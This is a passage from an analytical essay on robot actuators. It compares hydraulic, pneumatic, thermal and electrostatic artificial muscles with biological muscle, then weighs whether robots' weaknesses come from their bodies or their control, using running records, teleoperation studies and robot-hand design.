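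The specific power of a hydraulic cylinder is often given as 2,000 W/kg, almost seven times muscle's peak. But a cylinder only passes on power from a pump, which the robot also has to carry. Madden gives the example of BLEEX, a load-carrying exoskeleton from Berkeley. With its engine, valves and pistons included, its power per kilogram was about the same as muscle's or a bit lower. That is a drop of 85 to 95% from the cylinder's figure, depending on whether one uses Madden's peak or sustained figure for muscle. The comparison is a little unfair to hydraulics, because BLEEX made its own power from petrol, while figures for motors usually leave out the battery. Even so, the cylinder is a small part of what a hydraulic robot has to carry.

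The valves waste most of the energy. A simple system keeps its fluid at one supply pressure, high enough for the heaviest job. If the supply is at 20 MPa and an empty arm needs only 2 MPa to move, the cylinder still uses the same volume of fluid at 20 MPa, and the valve turns nine-tenths of the energy into heat. Walking wastes a lot of energy this way because the loads are mostly light, with short bursts of heavy ones. BLEEX used three times as much energy to walk as a person does.

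### Why Atlas changed to electric motors

In April 2024 Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic version of Atlas, a humanoid robot known for its parkour, and replaced it with an electric one. In *Electric new era for Atlas*, the company presented the change as a move from research to a product, starting in the factories of its main owner, the carmaker Hyundai. It named no technical fault in hydraulics.

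In IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas*, Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, said it had already found while developing its four-legged robot Spot that light electric motors could have "sufficient responsiveness and strength". The company also said the electric Atlas was stronger than the hydraulic one, and stronger than an elite athlete at most joints, but gave no figures for either claim.

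Once electric motors were strong enough, the other considerations favored them over hydraulics. In *Top US-based humanoid robotics firm pivots to China-dominated all-electric tech race*, Zhang describes electric robots as quieter, more efficient, cheaper to run and less prone to breakdowns. Drives & Controls' *Hydraulic humanoid retires and electric successor is revealed* notes that the farewell video for the old Atlas shows fluid gushing out after accidents. Such leaks are tolerable in a laboratory, but a car factory that wants robots working around the clock would have to clean them up.

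The 2026 version of the robot shows what the company gained. In *Trends in Robotics*, Boston Dynamics' hardware engineers say that nearly all the joints use one of two standard actuators, which makes spares and repairs much simpler. They estimate that the actuators perform two to five times better than anything on sale, "depending on what metric you're interested in", which makes the claim imprecise. The robot doesn't need the pump and hoses to every limb that a hydraulic one would. Metal fins cool its joints, and its only fan is in its head.

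In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert*, Boston Dynamics founder Marc Raibert describes a small hydraulic package that holds a motor, pump, filters, heat exchanger and valves, and concludes that "hydraulics could still have a ways to go." He may be right, but the Atlas case is fairly strong evidence that large joints no longer need hydraulics.

Very heavy robots may be an exception. *An Energy-Efficient Gas–Oil Hybrid Servo Actuator with Single-Chamber Pressure Control* (2026) argues that hydraulics are fast, stiff and powerful for their weight, so they still have a crucial role in legged machines that carry high loads. It also calls energy efficiency a critical bottleneck for these machines.

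### Hydraulic hands

Hydraulics make more sense in a hand than in a leg, because a small piston gives as much torque per kilogram as a large one, while a small motor gives less than a large one. Seal friction and leakage reduce this advantage somewhat, since they matter more in a small cylinder. The pump can also sit in the robot's torso or on the floor, where its weight is less of a problem.

Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company, has chosen hydraulics for its robot hands. Its *Engineering Robotic Hands for Industry* describes a hand with 17 degrees of freedom that works at low pressure with little fluid and holds static loads with minimal energy. In 2026 the company showed the hand turning a cube in its fingertips to ten target orientations in a row without dropping it. The fluid also gives the hand a crude sense of touch. New Atlas' *Remarkable robotic hand can now manipulate the objects that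 it's holding* explains that when something presses on a finger, the pressure in its fluid line changes slightly, and the controller can work out the force from that change.

According to The Robot Report, Sanctuary AI claims that its hydraulics have ten times the power density of servos and cables, but concedes that hydraulics can be more finicky and need more maintenance than electric systems. The company reports that its valves have run for more than 2 billion cycles with no sign of leakage. That many cycles would take 63 years at one per second, but under eight months if a valve switched 100 times a second to control a finger smoothly. The test also covers only the valves, and other parts can leak too. As of mid-2026 the company said that its hands would enter pilot programmes "soon", so customers have yet to confirm any of these claims.

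A hand designed for places where electronics fail, such as inside a damaged reactor, has its pump much further from the fingers. Nakata (2026), in *A Water-Hydraulic, Electronics-Free Robotic Hand*, drove a human-sized hand through thin water-filled tubes 20 and 50 metres long, with no electronics at the hand end. One fingertip pressed with up to 144 newtons at 7.5 MPa, above the hand's design pressure of 5 MPa. With the 50-metre tube, three fingers picked up a bolt, grasped tools and held a toolbox by its handle.

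Water hardly compresses, so a finger driven by it grips firmly but handles delicate objects poorly. Nakata therefore injected air into the line to act as a spring. Pushing the finger back by a millimetre raised the pressure by about 0.03 MPa with no air, but by only 0.004 to 0.018 MPa with a lot of air, which made the finger roughly 1.5 to 9 times softer. In that softer state, one finger stayed in contact with an egg while someone moved the egg around, and the egg did not break. These are demonstrations rather than success rates, but it would be hard for a motor in the finger to provide both the 144 newtons of force and such gentle contact.

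### Compressed air

Pneumatic cylinders work like hydraulic ones but use air at about 0.6 MPa above atmospheric pressure instead of oil at 20 MPa. They are light, clean and cheap, and a leak releases only air. Factories use them widely in grippers that only open and close.

Pneumatic actuators are much worse at stopping halfway, because air compresses easily. Suppose a piston rests on a 10 cm column of fluid at an absolute pressure of 0.7 MPa, and the load increases enough to raise the pressure by a tenth. The piston sinks about a centimetre if the fluid is air, but only about 5 micrometres if it is hydraulic oil, which is around 2,000 times stiffer. A controller can correct for this by adding or venting air, but the air takes time to flow through the tubes, and by then the load may have changed again.

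Compression also wastes energy. Air supplied at seven times atmospheric pressure p₀ does 6p₀V of work as it pushes a piston through a cylinder of volume V. Compressing that air takes at least 7p₀V × ln 7, or 13.6p₀V, if the compressor stays perfectly cool. If the air heats up during compression and then cools in the tank, it takes 18.2p₀V. So the efficiency is at most 44%, and more realistically 33%, before counting friction, leaks and losses in the compressor's motor.

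Soft pneumatic actuators are even less efficient, at about 3% according to Gravert and colleagues. Much of the energy goes into stretching rubber and pressurizing air that the valves then release.

The best known is the McKibben muscle, a rubber tube inside a braided sleeve. When air inflates the tube, the threads of the braid can't stretch, so the sleeve gets fatter and shorter and pulls on whatever is attached to its ends. If θ is the angle between the threads and the muscle's length, and A is the cross-section of the tube, an ideal McKibben muscle pulls with a force

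F = pA(3cos²θ − 1)/sin²θ.

If the threads start at 25 degrees, the bracketed terms equal 8.2, so air at 0.5 MPa produces a stress of about 4 MPa, more than ten times the peak for biological muscle. The braid multiplies the pressure much as a gear multiplies torque. As the actuator shortens, θ grows and the force drops, reaching zero at 54.7 degrees. At that angle the actuator has shortened by 36%, which is within the range of biological muscle. Gravert and colleagues cite strains of 40 to 300% for these actuators, but values above 100% must describe soft actuators that stretch, because nothing can shorten by more than its own length.

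A McKibben muscle is therefore strong, light and springy, like natural muscle, but it needs a compressor, and each muscle needs its own valve and a fairly thick tube. Friction between the braid and the rubber also makes its length at a given pressure depend on which way it last moved. Components are improving. *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands* (Ma, 2025) reports fabric bellows rated for millions of cycles and valves that respond in milliseconds. Better valves improve control, but they can't recover the energy lost in compressing the air.

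### Muscles that run on heat

A shape-memory alloy, usually nickel and titanium, has two crystal structures. A wire made of it is easy to stretch when cool. Heating the wire, typically to around 90 °C, switches the alloy to its other structure, and the wire pulls back to its original length with a stress of about 200 MPa. Madden puts the change in length at up to 10%. An electric current through the wire supplies the heat, so the actuator can be just a wire and a battery.

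Shape-memory alloy wire pulls 600 times as hard as muscle of the same thickness, and it works well in valves and small latches. In a robot arm, it is slow and inefficient. It can't relax until it has cooled, so a thick wire may take many seconds per cycle. It is also a heat engine, so when it works between 90 °C and a room at 20 °C it can turn at most 19% of its heat into work, and real wires convert only a few per cent.

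Liquid-crystal elastomers are rubbers with rod-shaped molecules aligned in one direction. Heat disrupts this alignment, and the rubber shrinks along that direction, often by around 40%. Light-absorbing dyes can supply the heat, so the rubbers can work without cables, which Ma lists among their advantages for soft hands. They are much weaker than metal wires and also have to cool.

In 2014 a team led by Carter Haines at the University of Texas at Dallas made artificial muscles from coiled polymer fibres, using fishing line and sewing thread. Heat makes such fibres swell sideways and shrink slightly in length. This untwists a tightly twisted fibre, and if the fibre has been twisted until it coils, the untwisting pulls the coils together. The muscles shortened by up to 49% and delivered 5,300 W/kg, about 18 times the peak power of natural muscle, but their efficiency was only around 1%.

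Lifting ten kilograms by half a metre in one second takes 49 joules, so at 1% efficiency a nylon fibre has to take in 4,900 joules of heat. Nylon absorbs about 1.7 joules per gram for each degree it warms. The 9 grams that could deliver enough power at 5,300 W/kg would therefore warm by more than 300 °C and melt, while about 20 grams would warm by a more tolerable 140 °C.

Twenty grams of fibre is still far less than the 1.2 kg of muscle the lift requires. However, the fibre has to shed nearly all of those 4,900 joules as heat before it can lift again. At one lift every five seconds, that is almost a kilowatt. A one-kilowatt-hour battery would last for about 730 lifts, compared with 29,000 for an actuator as efficient as muscle. Holding the load at the top also takes energy, because the fibre has to stay hot. These limits matter little for a window blind that opens once each morning, but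 they rule the fibre out for an assembly-line arm, at least until someone finds a way to heat and cool it without wasting 99% of the energy.

### Muscles that run on voltage

Artificial muscles driven by electric fields avoid the heat. A dielectric elastomer is a thin rubber film with a stretchy electrode on each side. Opposite charges on the electrodes attract each other and squeeze the film, which gets thinner and spreads out. The squeezing pressure is ε₀ε_r E², where E is the electric field, ε₀ is a physical constant and ε_r measures how strongly the material responds to a field. For rubber with ε_r of about 3 in a field of 100 million volts per metre, the pressure is 0.27 MPa, close to muscle's peak stress. A film 0.01 mm thick needs 1,000 volts to reach that field.

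By Madden's figures, these films can more than double in length, some keep their full stroke at over 1,000 cycles per second, and the best store about 25 times as much work per unit of volume as muscle. The films perform best when a frame holds them stretched, by up to 500%, but the frame usually outweighs the film. Counting the frame brings the work per unit of volume down to roughly that of muscle. Madden also describes ferroelectric polymers, which change shape when an electric field turns the charged groups along their molecules. They reach 20 MPa but change length by only 7%, so they would need some equivalent of gears.

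HASELs (hydraulically amplified self-healing electrostatic actuators) don't need the frame. Each is a flat plastic pouch of oil with electrodes over part of it. When a voltage pulls the electrodes together, they zip shut from one edge and squeeze the oil into the rest of the pouch, which bulges into a cylinder. The pouch shortens as it bulges, so a chain of pouches contracts. Most HASELs need more than 6,000 volts. Gravert and colleagues cite a ten-channel power supply for them that weighs 250 grams, costs $1,200 and is 7 to 37% efficient.

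In their own experiment, they tried to lower the voltage. The energy that drives a pouch is ½CV², where the capacitance C rises with the insulator's relative permittivity, ε_r, and falls with its thickness. They replaced the usual 15-micrometre polyester, with an ε_r of 3.3, with a 5-micrometre layer of a polymer whose ε_r is about 40 in weak fields. The same energy should then need about a sixth of the voltage. The shell and aluminium electrodes came from a camping survival blanket. They hung weights from pouches 6 cm wide and measured how far and how fast the weights rose.

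The new pouches matched ordinary ones at voltages 4.9 to 6.6 times lower. At 1,100 volts they averaged 50.5 W/kg over a contraction, and at 1,300 volts they peaked at 132.7 W/kg while lifting 300 grams. That peak is within muscle's range but less than half of muscle's maximum. The fastest contraction, at 971% per second, was about twice muscle's top speed, but the load was only 22 grams. With 42 grams the pouch shortened by about 7%, and Gravert and colleagues acknowledge that it produces less force for its weight than muscle does. One pouch kept working after about 30 electrical breakdowns, each of which burned away a bit of electrode. The endurance test ran for 2,500 cycles, or 42 minutes at one per second, and the stroke shrank by a few per cent.

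The lower voltage made it possible to put the battery and electronics on board. A 30-gram gripper lifted a plastic block, and a robot fish swam at 3.8 cm per second. Half the gripper's weight was battery and electronics, though, which changes the comparison with muscle. The artificial muscle is promising, but its power supply doesn't yet provide enough power for its weight. The voltage converter drew at most 0.875 watts, and the two-channel supply weighed 15.5 grams. If all of that power reached the pouches and they turned 20% of it into work (typical for electrostatic actuators, according to the same paper), they would produce 11 watts per kilogram of supply, not counting their own weight.

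Buchner, Fukushima and colleagues (2024), in *Electrohydraulic musculoskeletal robotic leg for agile, adaptive, yet energy-efficient locomotion*, tested how well HASELs could drive a leg. The 225-gram leg had a carbon-fibre skeleton, a hip and a knee, and opposing packs of pouches that pulled on tendons. A boom kept it from falling over, and a cable supplied up to 10,000 volts from an external power supply. It jumped 128 mm, about 40% of its height. It also hopped over grass, sand, gravel and large rocks with one fixed pattern of voltages and no feedback from its joints, because the pouches give way when something pushes on them.

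The HASEL leg's main advantage was in standing still. Buchner and colleagues built a second leg of the same weight with electric motors and made both do squats. The motor leg used 25.3 watts on average and the HASEL leg used 0.306 watts, or 1.2% as much. Holding the raised position took 17 watts with motors and 0.0094 watts with pouches, because a charged pouch, like a closed hydraulic valve, needs only enough power to replace what leaks away.

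Buchner and colleagues point out that the motors in that comparison had no gears. For a given joint torque, a motor's heat falls with the square of the gear ratio. Ignoring friction and electronics, a 6:1 gear would have cut the 17 watts to about half a watt, and a 43:1 gear would have matched the pouches. Gears would also have made the motor leg stiffer and harder to push backwards, so the team left them out. The pouches are still better at combining softness with low holding power, but a sensible choice of motor and gears would remove most of the hundredfold gap.

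The HASEL actuators' peak power reached 580 W/kg, up from 160 in an earlier design and nearly twice muscle's. But they did only 7.4 joules of work per kilogram in one contraction, against up to 40 for muscle. The ten-kilogram lift would therefore take 6.6 kg of pouches, which is more than five times the muscle required and heavier than many whole robot arms. An estimate based on specific power alone would be only 84 grams, because it ignores how little work each contraction does.

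### Living muscle

Some laboratories grow real muscle on artificial frames. They mix muscle cells into a gel held between two anchors, the cells fuse into fibres along the line of tension, and electric pulses make the strip contract. In 2025 researchers from the University of Tokyo and Waseda University used strips of cultured human muscle to move the fingers of an 18 cm plastic hand into a scissors gesture.

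The hand had to float in liquid, and its muscles weakened after about ten minutes and needed an hour to recover. Oxygen reaches only a fraction of a millimetre into tissue without blood vessels, so the team had to roll up many thin strips to get a usable force. Muscle outside a body lacks the supply of fuel, oxygen and cooling that makes it such a good actuator. Ma counts self-repair among the benefits of such hybrids, but a factory robot's muscles would need a warm, sterile bath of nutrients to keep repairing themselves.

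### The actuators side by side

| Actuator | Stress (MPa) | Strain | Peak power (W/kg) | Bandwidth | Efficiency | Drive | Cycle life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 0.35 | 20–40% | 300 | about 8 Hz | 40% | nerve signals | over 1 billion (heart) |
| Hydraulic cylinder | 20 | set by stroke | 2,000 | tens of Hz | varies with load | 20 MPa | n/a |
| Pneumatic cylinder | 0.6 | set by stroke | n/a | a few Hz | under 44% | 0.6 MPa | n/a |
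| McKibben muscle | 4 | 36% | n/a | a few Hz | about 3% | 0.5 MPa | n/a |
| Shape-memory wire | 200 | up to 10% | n/a | about 1 Hz | a few per cent | about 90 °C | n/a |
| Coiled nylon fibre | n/a | up to 49% | 5,300 | a few Hz | about 1% | about 160 °C | n/a |
| Dielectric elastomer film | 0.27 | over 100% | n/a | over 1,000 Hz | 20–90% | over 1,000 V | tens of millions |
| HASEL pouch | n/a | 15–24% | 133–580 | about 10 Hz | about 20% | 1,100–10,000 V | thousands to over 1 million |
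| Liquid-crystal elastomer | n/a | about 40% | n/a | under 1 Hz | n/a | heat or light | n/a |
| Living muscle on a frame | n/a | n/a | n/a | about 1 Hz | n/a | electric pulses | n/a |

The cycle life and efficiency range for elastomers come from Madden, and the HASEL figures come from Gravert, Buchner and their colleagues. Several of the round numbers for fluids and heated materials are typical engineering values rather than measurements of one device. The rows are also not directly comparable, because the power figures for the cylinder, the fibre and the pouches exclude the pump, the heater and the high-voltage supply, respectively.

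Published data on artificial muscles are often incomplete. *Data-driven Actuator Selection for Artificial Muscle-Powered Robots* (Henderson, Zhi and colleagues, 2021) compiles 678 data points from published work. Of these, 619 include strain, but only 100 include efficiency, 81 power density and 73 bandwidth. Researchers tend to measure what their material is good at, so a muscle with high strain and no published efficiency is probably inefficient. Extreme values are also suspect. The highest power density in the collection, 20,000 watts per gram, is most likely a mix-up of grams and kilograms, because it would give one gram of material the output of a small motorcycle.

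A usable artificial muscle has to do reasonably well in every column of the table. A joint's useful output depends on force multiplied by stroke and speed, less the weight of the supply, and is limited by how many cycles the material lasts. A single very bad figure, such as the 1% efficiency of nylon or the 7.4 joules per kilogram of the HASEL leg, outweighs a record figure in another column. Biological muscle holds few records, but Garcia, Arevalo and colleagues (2011) observe in *On the Biomimetic Design of Agile-Robot Legs* that it also works as a brake, a spring, a damper and a strut. The table measures none of these functions, and a motor has to imitate them with software or extra parts.

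Henderson and colleagues describe the spread of artificial muscles into robots as relatively slow despite decades of research. In a 2007 review, Madden judged dielectric elastomers "ripe for application" and pointed to a start-up that already sold them. Madden also expected better transmissions, springs and energy storage to let ordinary motors match muscle. The second forecast has proved much more accurate, as the electric Atlas shows. Artificial muscles could still improve quickly, but a forecast of capable robot arms and legs does not depend on them. The outlook for fingers is less certain because motors are weakest at that size, and there is still a good case for hydraulic hands.

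## Is the body at fault, or the control?

Motors large enough for an arm or a leg already match muscle in torque and power per kilogram, yet robots still handle objects and cross rough ground worse than people and animals do. There are two ways to find out whether the machinery or its control causes the gap. One is to compare robots with animals part by part and see whether differences in the parts explain it. The other is to have a person control the robot and see how much more it can do.

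### Good parts, worse runners

*Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) makes the part-by-part comparison for running, which it defines as any movement on legs. It finds animals ahead of robots on all three of its measures: range, agility and robustness (how well a runner copes with injury, heavy loads or a change of terrain). Ranger, the robot with the longest range, walked 65 km on one battery charge and used half as much energy for its weight as a walking person, but it walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it.

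*Why animals can outrun robots* divides runners into five subsystems and collects measurements of each. The main figures come from its supplementary materials (Burden, 2024).

| Subsystem | Measure | Biological | Engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Usable stored energy (kWh/kg) | 6.7 | 2.7 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) |
| Power | Delivered power (kW/kg) | 1.2 | 0.2 (petrol), 10.9 (battery) |
| Frame | Strength for density (kPa·m³/kg) | under 90 | 516 (carbon fibre) |
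| Actuation | Peak torque (N·m/kg) | 6–133 | 14–164 |
| Actuation | Power (W/kg) | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000 (bare motor) |
| Sensing | Smallest detectable strain | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Control | Signal delay, as a fraction of the leg's natural period | 0.004 | 0.000005 |
| Control | Neurons | 1 million to 86 billion | 10,000 to 1 million |

Engineered parts outperform biological ones in most rows of the table. Biology does better on stored energy and on neurons, although the engineered figure for neurons covers only chips that imitate nerve cells, and most robots run on ordinary processors. Animals also have far more touch and stretch sensors than robots, which typically have one position sensor per joint. The number of touch receptors in a person is listed as about 200,000 in the paper but 20,000 in its supplement. The larger number is more plausible, since a single hand has about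 17,000, according to a count quoted in Inference Magazine.

The row for actuator power overstates the advantage of motors. The peak power advantage of at least a factor of ten that Burden and colleagues report holds only for bare motors spinning fast. The supplement also lists three complete joints with gears or screws and a spring, which deliver 94, 329 and 426 W/kg. Human knee muscles deliver 117 W/kg and the flight muscles of quail 350 W/kg. The same three joints produce between 48 and 164 N·m/kg, against 133 N·m/kg for the muscles that bend a human elbow. (That elbow figure is about twice the estimate derived earlier from stress and strain, and describes a brief all-out effort.) Complete joints are therefore roughly level with muscle, which is enough for the argument because it requires only that the parts be about as good.

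### The imaginary cyborg

Burden and colleagues reason that if robots' parts are about as good as animals' but whole robots perform much worse, engineers must be bad at putting the parts together. In a thought experiment, they combine the best animal and robot parts into one runner, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors all over the body, fast wiring and an enormous neural network. Nobody can build this runner, but one could simulate it. They suspect that even a simulated runner with unbreakable limbs, ideal actuators, perfect information about its own state and almost unlimited computing power would not come close to a real animal's agility or robustness.

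This is a guess, because they did not run the simulation. The rest of the case is an argument by elimination, which works only if the measurements capture what matters about each part. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, an informal commentary on the paper, Burden concedes that these measurements evidently fail to predict how well a whole body performs. That could mean that integration is the problem, or that the table leaves out something important about the parts.

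The commentary adds two more caveats. Burden estimates that a runner powered by metabolism could travel ten times as far without refuelling as one powered by petrol, and nearly a hundred times as far as one powered by batteries. (The stored-energy figures in the table imply less, about 2.5 and 35 times.) The advantage disappears where the runner can recharge, as it could in a factory. Burden also finds the spread of sensors through an animal's body "quite compelling" as a source of agility and robustness, but doubts that engineers would know how to use so much information if they had it.

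"Integration" covers both a robot's body and its control, so it doesn't fully support either side of the dispute over robot bodies. Kaushik Jayaram, one of the paper's authors, told CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* that a design optimised for forward speed may turn badly. A software update can change how a robot uses its legs, but it can't redistribute their weight. The paper therefore gives little support to the view that robots need only better software, and it counts against the view that they need a new kind of actuator.

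### Faster than Usain Bolt

Humanoid robots can now outrun people, although in 2024 Burden and colleagues wrote that "animals are still faster at all scales." At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots also beat the men's records for 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the high jump. A year earlier, the winning robot took 88 seconds to run 400 metres, more than twice the human record (Popa, *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, 2026). In April 2026, a humanoid won the Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record*.

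A four-legged robot called BP2 shows more clearly where such gains can come from. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the torque needed to swing a leg. At 10 metres per second, a thigh moving backwards must reverse so quickly that the hip needs about 250 N·m, 2.5 times what the motor can produce. But all the legs are attached to the same trunk, so when one leg accelerates, it pushes on the trunk, which pushes on the other legs. With the right timing, these pushes supply much of the missing torque. The effect is stronger when the legs are heavy compared with the trunk, whereas designers of walking robots usually make legs as light as possible.

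The team used a computer to choose the robot's mechanical parameters and gait together. BP2 reached 10.74 metres per second outdoors, and its hind legs drew peaks of 1,620 and 1,765 watts. The previous record-holder among electric four-legged robots ran at 6.5 metres per second with a peak motor power of about 1,706 watts. BP2 was 65% faster with about the same motor power, which is good evidence for the integration theory. However, the improvement required a new body as well as a new controller.

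BP2 is still slower than most animals of its size. The formula for mammals that Tao and colleagues use predicts a top speed of about 60 km/h for a typical 36-kilogram mammal, while BP2 reached 39. It also starts slowly, accelerating at 2.38 metres per second squared over the first five metres, compared with 2.8 for untrained adults and 4.8 for a trained sprinter. On a treadmill it held more than 10 metres per second for 86 seconds, during which its hardest-working hip heated by about 1.8 °C every second, or about 155 °C in total.

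These results are also all for running in a straight line or around a known track. One of the record-breaking humanoids in Beijing, which ran the 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, fell when it hit the padded barrier at the finish. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at UCLA, says in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. The cyborg argument was about agility and robustness in that wider sense, so the sprint records do not refute it.

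### Why hands may be different

Success at running also does not show that robot hands will succeed. A runner repeats the same cycle on one surface, and BP2's energy sharing depends on that repetition, so it would not help a hand start a nut on a thread. A hand also touches each object in several places at once, and the next object may have a different shape, weight and stiffness.

Burden and colleagues also find that biological parts compare better with engineered ones in insect-sized runners than in human-sized ones. Finger motors fall between the two in size, and small motors produce less torque per kilogram than large ones. A part-by-part comparison of hands would therefore probably favour biology more than the comparison of legs did, even without counting touch.

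### Putting a person in control

Teleoperation tests hands more directly. The argument goes like this:

1. A person does a task through a robot body.
2. That body is therefore good enough for the task, at least at the speed the person managed.
3. An AI that controls bodies as well as people do could do the task with the same body.

Binder relies on this argument, citing remote manipulators that have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, remote-controlled submersibles that have built underwater structures, and robotic surgery. A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's article goes further, saying that after an intelligence explosion "all robotics becomes no harder than teleoperated robotics."

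If the operator succeeds at a task, the robot's body is good enough for it, which refutes, for that task, the premise that the hardware has shortcomings no controller can overcome. Failure doesn't prove the body inadequate, because the fault may lie with the cameras, the controls or the operator.

Some of the classic examples, however, show only that a person can do skilled work with a two-fingered gripper. They are not evidence about motors, because a person supplies the force. Binder also mentions amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable that the amputee's own muscles pull. Many nuclear manipulators are similar, with linkages that carry the operator's movements through a shielding wall. Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2016), in *Towards advanced robotic manipulation for nuclear decommissioning*, report that most remote handling in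 the nuclear industry still used 1960s-style mechanical devices of this sort.

The JET fusion reactor in England provides a better test. Its operators work inside the reactor through Mascot, a two-armed robot with simple grippers whose controls let them feel some of the forces on its arms. *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?* (Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) analyses videos of the installation of 50 wall tiles weighing about 10 kg each. The operator had to place each tile with both robot arms, then pick up a tool and fasten two dowels and two bolts. Remote maintenance at JET has also included welding and cutting screw threads. A robot without fingers has therefore done work close to the assembly that an automated industry would need.

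The work was difficult, even though the tiles had alignment pins to guide them into place. Unplanned actions took up 30% of the time, and in the worst case an operator lost 28 minutes on a tile that needed only a small adjustment. A new operator could take up to 24 months to reach expert level. This counts against another claim in the reader's comment, that people become good at using an arbitrary teleoperated robot within hours.

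### Speed and success against bare hands

Boessenkool and colleagues do not compare these times with bare-handed work, but a few recent experiments do make such comparisons.

| Task | Equipment | Bare hands or manual | With the device | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a pen | Two teleoperated arms | 7 s | 31 s | 4.4 |
| Moving an eye-surgery instrument | Teleoperated instrument | 37 s | 111 s | 3.0 |
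| Pouring | Prosthetic hand | 6.4 s | 19 s | 3.0 |

The pen result comes from *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), in which operators succeeded in all 40 attempts both with their hands and through the robot. They also poured water in all 40 attempts, and folded towels and opened boxes in 39 out of 40. The surgical figures are medians from the fourth trial in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026). The pouring row comes from *Watch, Learn, Assist* (2026), in which learned software issued the prosthesis's commands, so it is not a pure test of human control.

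Some comparisons are less favourable. In *Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations*, Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues (2022) had people carry out radiation surveys inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for hazardous materials. A commercial teleoperated arm did significantly worse than manual work, and the researchers judged that it might damage the equipment inside. Binder gives no times or success rates for undersea vehicles, and there is no manual time to compare with at depths divers can't reach. Those vehicles therefore show what is possible, but not how efficient it is.

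On simple tasks, a good teleoperated system succeeds nearly as often as bare hands but takes three or four times as long. Longer hours may make up for the slower speed, since a machine working at a quarter of human speed for all 168 hours of the week does as much as a person does in 42. But it would have to run reliably without someone standing by to step in, which these experiments did not test.

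### How much of the slowness comes from the robot?

Remote operators watch through cameras, get little sense of touch and tend to be cautious, so their times may understate what the hardware can do. In the eye-surgery experiment, operators moved the instrument along a shorter path remotely than by hand, but at about a quarter of the speed, and they used 58 movements instead of about 16. The difference in time shrank with practice, which suggests that the unfamiliar control slowed them more than the machine's physical limits did.

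The choice of controls also matters a lot. In the two-armed experiment, folding a towel took 234 seconds with virtual-reality controls, 179 with a low-cost system called GELLO, and 157 with software that helps the operator avoid failures.

Robots can also move faster than their operators drive them. *RePace* (2026) retrained a robot arm that had learned to stack cups from human demonstrations, using sped-up versions of those demonstrations. The average time fell from 41.6 to 21.4 seconds, and the arm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 23 before. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes a robot that stacks a three-cup pyramid at human pace, in about 3.5 seconds. An earlier system trained on teleoperated demonstrations took 14.7 seconds and succeeded less than half as often. The two systems come from different research groups, so differences in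 equipment may explain part of that gap.

Some of the slowness does come from the hardware, though. In *YUBI* (2026), ten people did a set of tasks with their bare hands and with two designs of hand-held gripper. They used no remote link or robot arm, so any difference in performance had to come from the grippers. The better gripper was between 1.4 and 4.2 times as fast as the other, but still slower than bare hands. Both grippers picked up large nuts almost every time, but with the smallest nuts, made for a 3 mm bolt, the better one succeeded about three times as often. Even a perfect controller would presumably have trouble with small parts if it had to use the worse gripper.

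The same goes for touch. If a robot has force sensors but the remote link doesn't pass their signals to the operator, an AI could use information the operator never had. If the fingertips have no sensors, the AI will get no more touch information than the operator did. The third step of the argument also depends on the AI controlling bodies as well as people do. Read points out that people are very good at working around bad equipment, so a less capable AI might need a better hand to get the same result.

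### Selected demonstrations, wear and untried tasks

Sceptics can also object that demonstrations are selected. This is true of promotional videos, which rarely show failed attempts. It is less true of the JET study, which covered every tile on two of the reactor's beams and all three of its qualified operators, or of experiments that report 40 attempts per task. But researchers still choose the tasks, and a perfect score at picking up pens is little evidence that a robot can wire a fuse box.

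Doing a task once also doesn't show that a robot can do it for years. JET provides only partial evidence of that. One of its operators had 33 months of experience on the job, so the system has lasted through long campaigns, but it is a single installation with specialist staff. Teleoperation can show that a body is capable of a task, but not that it is cheap or durable enough to do that task in a million factories.

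Finally, the argument doesn't cover tasks that nobody has tried remotely. A company could test such a task fairly cheaply by having a skilled operator control a robot. If the operator still failed after months of practice with good controls, that would be strong evidence that the robot's body was at fault. Parts of construction have in effect passed this test already, because excavator and crane drivers do the work by moving levers that control the machine. Neither Binder nor Inference Magazine offers measurements for jobs such as pulling cable through a finished wall or replacing a worn seal deep inside a machine.

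## Robot hands: strength, touch and whether fingers are needed

A person who pulls cable through a finished wall or replaces a seal deep inside a machine often can't see the work and does it by feel. The human hand has 27 bones and about 24 degrees of freedom. Each finger, including the thumb, has four, and the rest let the palm fold slightly. Fabisch and colleagues count more than 30 muscles that move the hand. The largest are in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons that cross the wrist. Smaller muscles in the palm spread the fingers and help steer the thumb.

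The same review gives a strong young man's grip as 662 newtons, enough to hold up 67 kg. A pinch between thumb and fingertip reaches about 70 newtons, according to Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI*. People don't control all 24 movements separately. Bending one finger tends to move its neighbours too, and in most types of grasp only three fingers exert force while the others make fine adjustments.

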